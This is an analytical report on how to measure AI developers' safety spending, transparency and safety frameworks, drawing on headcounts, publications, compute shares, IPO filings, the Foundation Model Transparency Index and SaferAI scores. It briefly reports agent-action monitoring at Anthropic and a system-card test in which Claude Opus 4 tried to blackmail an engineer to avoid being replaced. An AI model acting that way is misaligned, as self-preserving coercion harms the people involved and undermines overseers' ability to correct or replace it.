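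Monitoring is harder to classify. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and it screens each action before an agent carries it out. Soni reports more than a billion screening decisions that month, with about one in 47,000 actions blocked, or at least 21,000 in total. The screening guards against unauthorised actions, but it also makes it practical to run that many agents. A strict reading of the narrow definition excludes screening because it isn't research, though it deals directly with the danger the research is about.

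A delayed release may cost more than any of these activities without appearing as an expense. Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). If a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month, a month's delay could cost the company nearly that much. The actual loss is hard to establish, because some customers will buy later and the company can use the computing power for other work in the meantime. A company might also blame safety for a delay that had another cause.

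Turning customers away has a similar cost. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and, according to Zvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would lose part of that revenue. Some of the violations may have had nothing to do with danger, since a breach of commercial terms can be purely contractual. Lost revenue is a real cost of caution, but it should be reported separately from safety spending because estimating it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise.

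A company's owners may also pay for safety work. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its plans for keeping advanced AI under control, part of its answer was about its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. In March 2026, the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That money also supports other causes and outside organisations, so adding it to OpenAI's own budget would be a poor measure of how OpenAI divides its resources.

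### Counting staff

Headcount estimates divide the number of safety staff by total staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate of this kind in March and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

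Olson's image of safety staff fitting on one airliner is believable if safety work is defined narrowly. A large airliner carries perhaps 300 to 400 passengers, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, by Zvi's reading of its prospectus. If all 400 passengers worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 8% of its workforce, and if they were spread over several companies, they would be a much smaller share of each. Anthropic probably had fewer employees when Olson wrote, which would raise the percentage somewhat. Under a broad definition that includes security engineers and moderators, the companies' safety staff would not fit on one plane.

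The Future of Life Institute tried to replace such estimates with the companies' own numbers. In a survey, it asked companies how many full-time technical staff each safety team had, and told them to count each person only once, by primary team. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI described teams under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, with projects on interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic listed its alignment, interpretability, safeguards and red-team groups, and Meta named its preparedness, alignment and security teams. None of the three gave headcounts, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind.

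Z.ai, the only company that gave a number, looks worse than three companies that gave none, because its number is small. Ranking the companies on this answer would punish Z.ai for being more open than the others.

Even full answers would have left errors in both directions. Counting people by their primary team misses a product engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards, and counts in full a safety researcher who spends half her time improving the product. Headcount also treats a contract moderator and a senior scientist as equal, although the scientist may cost many times as much. Asking how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would account for divided roles but not for differences in pay.

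The most serious gap in estimates based on headcount is that they leave out computing power, which costs Anthropic more than everything else combined. A company could put a tenth of its staff on safety but give them hardly any computing power for experiments. Another could have few safety staff who use a great deal of it, especially as AI agents take over more of the research.

### Counting publications

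Research papers have the advantage that anyone can count them. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He gave only the titles to a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, which estimated how likely each post or paper was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's research over time.

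The results did not match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's was improving slightly, while Anthropic's was falling steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that it might rank level with OpenAI if judged on its recent output.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, and Finke's program missed those that appeared only there. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that blog over time, the omission alone could produce an apparent decline. A reader pointed out the omission when Finke posted the study to a discussion forum, and Finke agreed that the study needed a second version. He also noted that the companies' margins of error overlap or almost overlap, and he described the work as an accurate measurement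 of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying a single title could move a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Rounding loses more information. If the model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the best guess is that four are, but rounding each probability down to zero counts none.

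The main problem is that companies choose what to publish, which a larger sample wouldn't solve. Another reader argued that frontier developers rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, because doing so would help competitors. If a company had 100 safety projects and 300 capability projects, and published 80% of the safety work and 10% of the capability work, outsiders would see 80 safety papers and 30 capability papers. They would estimate that safety was 73% of its research, when the true share was 25%.

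Google DeepMind, however, publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the safety share of its papers. If the invented company also had 100 papers on proteins or weather, its apparent safety share would fall from 73% to 38%, with no change in its work on language models. Finke nonetheless thought that DeepMind's paper index reflected how its researchers spent their time better than the other companies' blogs did, because it is easier to get work listed in an index than featured on a company's front page.

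He proposed counting research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by number of authors, so that a short announcement would not count as much as a year's work by twenty people. This would still miss unpublished research, so publication counts are better evidence of what a company wants to share than of what it pays for.

### Promising computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety resources in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team doing this research disbanded in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI had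 published no running count of the computing power the team received, so outsiders had no record to check the promise or the report against.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by a certain date. Many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power, which would have been a much stronger commitment because the company's total was growing fast. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units and promises 20 of them to safety in equal parts over four years, or five units a year. If its total use is 100 units in the first year and doubles every year, the developer can keep its promise in full while safety's share falls from 5% in the first year to 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

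Doubling is a modest assumption. Anthropic's computing costs roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and in the first half of 2026 they were nearly four times what they had been a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A useful pledge would set a share of each year's total, define what counts towards it and commit the company to publishing the result.

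### Reading the accounts

A prospectus offers better evidence on costs than a survey or a promise, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's provides very good evidence on total costs but no figure for safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft in circulation in September did not disclose spending on safety research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists the main costs in the public version of 26 October as serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate entry for safety. Research on catastrophic risk presumably falls under research and development, and the filters that check customers' requests under the cost of serving them, but an investor can't separate either from the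 rest.

Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that its returns are unclear. It also warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Zvi thought the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, companies about to sell shares may have a reason to leave a safety spending figure out of their accounts even when it would make them look good.

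Anthropic's only figure on the subject comes from a 17 September blog post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power. According to Soni, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI.

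News organisations described these numbers in incompatible ways. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of computing resources went towards "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity than safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dated the sample to 13–20 July and treated the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which is not a measure of safety work. The Indian Express's account matches Soni's. The 6% is the safer figure to use because it appears in all these accounts.

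A 6% share for safety can be converted into a rough sum of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, and at most $640 million on free access. If safety took 6% of the $5.93 billion, it cost about $356 million in six months. That is 4% of all computing costs and 2% of all operating costs, so the same spending can accurately be reported as 6%, 4% or 2%, depending on which total is used.

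The estimate leaves out salaries. It also applies a figure from one week in July to the previous six months, and a single week can be unusual if it includes a large training run or safety test. Anthropic's category of research computing may also not match the one that Tom's Hardware worked out. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor this and similar measures from inside the company, which could eventually resolve some of these doubts.

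### An estimate with no accounts behind it

Guesses about safety spending can look like data when companies publish no figures. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, puts safety at 1–3% of the budget at OpenAI, 3–5% at Google DeepMind and 5–8% at Anthropic. These figures suggest a range of 1% to 8% for the industry, and the page presents them in tables next to revenue and staff numbers.

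The footnote to Anthropic's 5–8% reads "Author estimates" and refers to the company's public statements about the size and focus of its safety team, so the percentage is a guess based on headcount. For OpenAI, the table's only explanation is that safety spending fell after safety staff left. The wiki multiplies its percentages by its estimates of total costs to get annual safety spending of $400–700 million for Anthropic and $200–400 million for OpenAI.

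It then divides those sums by staff and by revenue, estimating that Anthropic spends $160,000 to $280,000 per employee on safety, and three to five times as much as OpenAI per dollar of revenue. These ratios add no new evidence about safety because they are calculated from the original guess.

Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on the wiki's inputs. The wiki assumed operating costs of $7 billion to $10 billion in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times gives $12.65 billion. If safety's estimated 5–8% share of operating costs is right, Anthropic spent about $630 million to $1 billion on it. If the estimate of $400–700 million is right, the share was only 3.2% to 5.5%. The wiki also divided safety spending by revenue of $9 billion, which was an annualized rate. Actual 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, and using that figure roughly doubles safety spending per dollar of revenue.

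The page warns that its figures rest on public statements, analysts' estimates and inference, that companies define safety differently, and that no frontier developer discloses its safety spending. A reader who copies a number from its tables into an article or a scorecard will probably omit those warnings.

### A worked estimate

A better estimate would combine staff with computing power and show how much depends on each. Let c be computing's part of all operating costs, h the part of the staff who work on safety, and k the part of computing power that goes to safety. If all other costs rise and fall with headcount, then

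Safety share = (1 − c) × h + c × k

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Computing made up $8.95 billion of that, so c is about 0.53. Nobody outside Anthropic knows h, so the values of h and k here are invented. If 10% of staff (h) and 1% of computing power (k) go to safety, the share is 0.47 × 10% + 0.53 × 1%, or 5.3%.

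A rater who used only headcount would have reported 10%, nearly twice as much. The two methods agree only when safety's share of computing equals its share of staff. The estimate also depends on the total used and the assumption about other costs.

| Invented values | All operating costs | Without computing for customers | All costs, no safety in partner fees and marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of staff, 1% of computing | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
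| 10% of staff, 10% of computing | 10.0% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| 25% of staff, 10% of computing (broad definition) | 17.1% | 20.8% | 12.5% |

The middle column of percentages excludes the $3.0 billion of computing for paying and free users from total spending. Some analysts would prefer this total, because serving a popular product is expensive and a company shouldn't look less careful merely because it has more customers. But the calculation leaves safety spending unchanged, which overstates the share under a broad definition. Some safety computing under that definition runs filters on customers' requests, and its cost should be subtracted from safety spending too.

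The last column corrects a weak assumption in the formula. Anthropic pays fees to the cloud companies that resell its models, and these fees don't vary with headcount. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The difference is 19% of revenue, or about $3.1 billion. The formula wrongly counts a tenth of that money as safety spending, and removing it lowers the first estimate from 5.3% to 3.4%.

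The formula also shows why a trend in the safety share can mislead. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion, an operating loss of $2.14 billion and computing costs of $2.33 billion, so c was about 0.71. If safety had taken 10% of staff and 1% of computing in both years, the safety share would still have risen from 3.6% to 5.3%, only because computing became a smaller part of total costs.

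Anthropic's own figure of 6% allows an estimate based partly on real data. If no safety computing went on serving customers, that figure implies a k of about 4%. With 10% of staff on safety, the formula then gives 6.8%, or 5.0% after the correction for partner fees and marketing. Before that correction, it gives 4.5% with 5% of staff on safety and 11.6% with 20%. Anthropic could narrow this range a great deal by publishing the size of its safety staff, which it did not give in the survey.

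### How large should the share be?

One benchmark for a lab's safety share dates from 2024, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That third is a share of research spending, so it isn't comparable to a share of all operating costs. Anthropic's 6% of research computing is a closer comparison, although it leaves out salaries and ethical use. To reach a third on that measure, the company would need to add another 27% of its research computing, which is probably more than it could add by counting dual-purpose work generously.

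The third is a judgement by experts about priorities. They wanted safety research to be comparable in scale to capability research, but did not calculate the point at which another dollar would stop being worthwhile. The EA Crux Project mentions a legal minimum of 5% of research spending as an example of what regulators might require. A company could meet that minimum and still fall far short of what the experts wanted.

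Economists have tried to calculate how much to spend on reducing AI risk from what people will pay to avoid death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying values avoiding death at $10 million. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000. In 2025, the Stanford economist Chad Jones used this reasoning to estimate that a purely selfish person should give up between 1% and 15% of income to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a simple lower estimate of 1.8% of national output. Adding only as much concern for strangers as governments show in their foreign-aid budgets raises the 1.8% to about 4%.

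The lower estimate would come to more than $500 billion a year in the United States, about 15 times Anthropic's total operating costs at the early-2026 rate. The model's result is therefore a target for a whole society, which could meet it through taxes, public research or slower growth, not a percentage for a single company's budget. The target also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that likelihood. If research could not reduce it at all, a selfish person should spend nothing on research.

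That uncertainty is the main objection to ranking companies by safety spending. A reader of Finke's study argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because it would be easier to lobby for shutting the companies down. On this view, a higher safety share is a bad sign. Most people who study the subject would not go that far, but they have no measured return on safety research to refute it with, and Anthropic told its investors that it doesn't have one either.

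Spending is only loosely related to safety, even if the research it funds is valuable. A company that automates its safety tests and runs the same ones at half the cost will report a lower share. Giving one official the power to stop a release costs little more than a salary, and it may prevent more harm than a large research group whose warnings managers can ignore. If a scorecard rewarded a higher share, the cheapest way for a company to raise its score would be to reclassify dual-purpose work as safety work.

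Very low safety spending is more informative than high spending. Trials with PhD-level experts, round-the-clock monitoring and repeated attempts to break a model's safeguards all need people and machines. A developer with a handful of safety engineers can't do much of this, whatever it promises in its policies. When spending is higher, a rater would have to look at what the money bought.

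## What transparency scores measure

Transparency is how much a company discloses about its systems, risks and practices, whether the information is favorable or not. It is easier to measure than spending because outsiders can check whether a document is public. The best-known measure is the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts disclosures on 100 topics. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers use to build other products. The AI Safety Index also grades companies on information sharing, using ten indicators.

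Treating a high score on either index as a sign of a careful company conflates four questions: whether the company discloses anything on a topic, whether the disclosure is complete, whether it is true, and whether it reveals safe practice.

A company can publish its system prompts without the disclosure being complete, easy to verify or a sign of safe practice. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and apps since August 2024, but the programmer Simon Willison found that it leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Outsiders can't easily check whether the published prompts are accurate, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025, one of which led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. Of the nine companies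 in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, and xAI got an F overall.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives each indicator a name, a short question, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. A company earns one point for each satisfactory disclosure, with no partial credit, for a total score out of 100.

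Of the 100 indicators, 34 are "upstream" and cover the data, computing power and money used to build the model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, for what and under which rules, and how the company watches for problems.

All indicators have the same weight, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as naming the outside experts who tested the model for dangers. Only ten indicators come under the headings of risks and model mitigations (safeguards added in training), while twelve cover how the company acquired its data. This is reasonable for an index that also serves people concerned about copyright, labour and energy, but it means a company could earn all 34 upstream points without mentioning any dangers.

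Developers can sometimes earn a point without a full answer. The data questions cover only the five largest sources of each kind, because companies disclosed nothing when earlier editions required more. A developer that trains on rented machines can earn the energy point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the cloud company that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer can usually earn the point by explaining this clearly.

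Other indicators have become stricter. "Text generation" no longer counts as a description of what a model can do, and a developer must now list the abilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a test that outsiders can reproduce, the developer must publish the code and prompts.

IBM, the top scorer, earned its point for risk evaluation by reporting seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 from a test of harmful outputs, covering subjects such as violence and leaks of personal information. But the scores are for Granite 3.0, although the Index rated Granite 3.3, and they don't show whether 0.81 on leaks is good enough for a model on sale.

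### How companies take part

In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The researchers wrote reports on six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

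Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, which often led to long e-mail exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified or corrected about 19 disclosures on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

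The scores therefore partly measure how much work a company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies can release facts outsiders could not have found, and that those that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. The team also compared the groups on six indicators for which any evidence would already be public, such as released code. The gap there was much smaller, with averages of 4.6 and 3.5 points, so the reporting method probably explains a good part of the overall difference.

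Outsiders can also miss public information. For the six companies without their own reports, the team ran an AI agent alongside its human search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. The team combined the findings, but some zeros may still mean only that nobody found the right page.

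### The scores, and why the average fell

The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The last column of the table adds up each company's points for risks and model mitigations, the two headings closest to safety.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risks and mitigations, 2025 (out of 10) |
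|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0 |

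Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored about twice as high as OpenAI overall but disclosed less about risks and safeguards. Most of the gap came from upstream questions, where OpenAI earned at most three of 34 points. Someone who cares mainly about safety would rank OpenAI above Writer.

The three editions gathered evidence differently. In October 2023 the researchers collected public documents on ten companies, which could then contest their scores. In May 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% agreed in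 2025.

The average then fell to 41. Stanford HAI concluded that AI companies had grown less transparent, while Stanford University (2025) reported the fall but noted that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had also changed, which affected the average more than either account suggests. The nine companies rated in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the overall drop therefore came from rating different companies, among them xAI and Midjourney. The remaining six points reflect both harder questions and less disclosure, and the averages can't show how much each contributed.

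Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a source in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI had once described in some detail how it detects and bans people who break its usage rules. In the corresponding passage for its o3 model, it said only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate those rules.

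### Signatures and public positions

Many of the ten indicators in the AI Safety Index's Information Sharing domain cover what a company has signed or what its leaders have said, so the domain only partly measures the same thing, despite its name. The table lists five indicators for which the Future of Life Institute recorded a plain answer for each company.

| Indicator | Companies that had done it by June 2026 |
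|---|---|
| Published system prompts | Anthropic, xAI |
| Published a detailed description of intended model behaviour | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Signed the EU's code of practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI signed one chapter |
| Signed the 2024 Seoul commitments | All except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud |

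The first two indicators concern how a system is meant to work. The third covers the Hiroshima process, which also produces real information because companies answer a long questionnaire on safety and governance and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The fourth and fifth record signatures, and the sixth records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey.

Three of the other four indicators depend largely on opinions and politics. One gives credit to companies that endorsed a statement the Institute organised in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company that published everything about its models but opposed the ban would miss credit that a secretive company could get by signing. Another indicator covers whether leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and a third covers how the company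 lobbies on AI laws. The fourth covers how companies report serious incidents to governments and to each other.

Public promises and lobbying are worth tracking, because a promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to and lobbying shows which rules it is willing to accept. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's disclosure bill and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. But this is evidence about a company's attitude to regulation, and a reader who sees a B- for "information sharing" will probably assume the grade measures how much information the company shares.

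Signatures are also weak evidence of conduct. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but have not published the safety frameworks they promised. The Institute notes this on the same sheet, so reviewers could take it into account. Companies that had signed at least part of the EU code averaged 11.2 points more on the Stanford index than those that hadn't, but only about four points more when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues also think the code was too recent to have affected the companies' scores.

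### Does more disclosure deserve a better safety grade?

The argument for giving transparent companies better safety grades rests on three partly true premises: disclosure allows scrutiny, scrutiny corrects faults, and companies with little to hide disclose more.

DeepSeek is a good test of the first premise because it published the parameters of its R1 model, so outsiders with suitable hardware can study R1 in more depth than any closed model. On the Stanford index, DeepSeek earned three of the four points for information about the model and four of the nine for computing power, but only one of the five for risks and none of the seven for monitoring after release. Outsiders still can't see which dangers the company looked for when deciding to release R1, what it found or who approved the release.

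DeepSeek isn't unusual among developers with open-weight flagship models. The five of them averaged 50 points in 2025, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30.

Closed developers can also disclose information that is hard for outsiders to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

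The second premise, that scrutiny corrects faults, holds only if someone checks and the company has a reason to respond. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also created AI Lab Watch, set up AISafetyClaims.org to compare companies' safety claims with the evidence in their reports. His main complaint was that companies often published test results that looked worrying and then declared the model safe without explaining why or saying which results would have changed their minds.

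A rater who only counts disclosures would give full marks to an honest, detailed report even if its evidence didn't support its conclusion. For example, a developer might report that its model answered 70% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, while human experts averaged 40%, and still conclude that the model gives would-be attackers no meaningful help. That conclusion might be right, since answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. But the developer would need evidence for it, such as a trial in which novices with the model still fail at the practical work.

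Stein-Perlman's public criticism doesn't seem to have fixed the problem, since safety frameworks still rarely set numerical thresholds. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed his website as last updated in September 2025, so he had apparently stopped checking while labs kept releasing new models.

Scrutiny has led some companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing on how they protect their models' parameters from theft. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies on the Stanford index disclosed such measures, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. These disclosures don't show that security improved.

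Economists have a formal version of the third premise. In a simple example, three sellers have products worth 90, 60 and 30, and buyers know only that the average is 60. The best seller gains by proving its quality. Buyers then know that the other two products average 45, so the seller whose product is worth 60 also gains by proving its quality. Only the worst seller stays silent, which makes silence a reliable sign of a bad product.

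This works only if companies lose little by disclosing and buyers can verify what they disclose, and neither is generally true of frontier AI. Google told the Stanford researchers that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. In its report, Anthropic gave the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Copyright lawsuits give both careful and careless developers a reason to keep quiet about training data. A company's silence on such matters is therefore weak evidence about safety. Not saying whether it tested for biological dangers is harder to excuse, because a company can reveal that it ran a test without revealing how it built the model.

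Even the most open companies can have alarming results to disclose. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it. Even in runs where the emails said that the replacement would share its values, the model tried to blackmail him 84% of the time. Only four of the 13 companies on the Stanford index, including Anthropic, tested their model's risks before release and reported the results when it came out. The lack of such reports from the other nine doesn't mean that their models behaved better.

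If raters marked Anthropic down for the blackmail result, other developers would have a reason not to run such tests or publish the results. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index seem to have avoided this mistake with Alibaba Cloud, which they praised for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. But treating the disclosure as proof of safety would be just as wrong, since the developer still needs to fix the behaviour.

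A company that discloses more should get a better transparency grade. Raters should also be more confident in its safety grade, which may go up or down. If the public evidence on a company that discloses nothing is consistent with any safety grade from F to B, a good report might narrow the range to between C- and C+. A rater who automatically raises the safety grade because the company published a report is ignoring the report's contents.

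### When disclosure becomes a legal duty

The law is starting to require much of what these indexes reward as voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

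The California law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state can enforce this only if it learns of a violation, and companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security. The law doesn't require the models to be safe, so a company could comply by truthfully describing weak precautions.

The European Union's AI Act requires only limited disclosure to the public. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its code of practice, and the Act's penalties for general-purpose models apply from August 2026. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report that includes each model's intended behaviour and system prompt, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing this information. Whether or not they sign the code, developers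 must publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 data indicators with the official template for this summary and expect scores to rise as a result. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the code.

An indicator that every company must satisfy no longer distinguishes between them. Four of the 100 indicators on the Stanford index already don't, including whether a company publishes its terms of use. Suppose a law makes ten indicators compulsory, and a leading company already meets eight of them while a weak one meets only one. Full compliance would raise the leader's score by two points and the weak company's by nine, narrowing the gap by seven points even though neither had become more willing to disclose.

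The indicators most likely to lose their value are publishing a safety framework, setting out risk thresholds, summarising risk tests and naming the main sources of training data. Readers will also learn less from whether a company reports serious incidents to a government. Signing the EU code will matter less because companies that offer their models in Europe must obey the underlying law anyway.

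Other indicators should remain useful because no law requires labs to publish the information. These include published system prompts, tests that outsiders can repeat, overlap between training and test data, and usage figures. Public accounts of incidents also belong here, since the public can't see confidential reports to a state office.

For some time, transparency scores may also partly reflect which companies are covered by laws such as California's. Unlike a large American company, a small developer, or one whose models fall below the computing threshold, could lack a framework simply because no law requires it to have one.

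Even when every company has published the required safety framework, raters can distinguish between companies by grading the frameworks. All five American companies in the AI Safety Index had published one by June 2026, so a yes-or-no indicator would have given them all the same score. Reviewers who read the frameworks gave them grades ranging from a B- for Anthropic to a D for xAI.

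## How far different ratings agree

A safety grade is easier to trust when other raters reach a similar result using different methods. Four ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, the now inactive website AI Lab Watch, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All four rank Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies, but they disagree about the order of the other three.

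### How SaferAI rates frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which known dangers the company watches for, how it looks for new ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
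- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds trigger extra safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework addresses it. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". For example, Anthropic got 75% on whether the company has an executive in charge of risk, while three companies that mention a similar role got 25% and most of the others got 0%.

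| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
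| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

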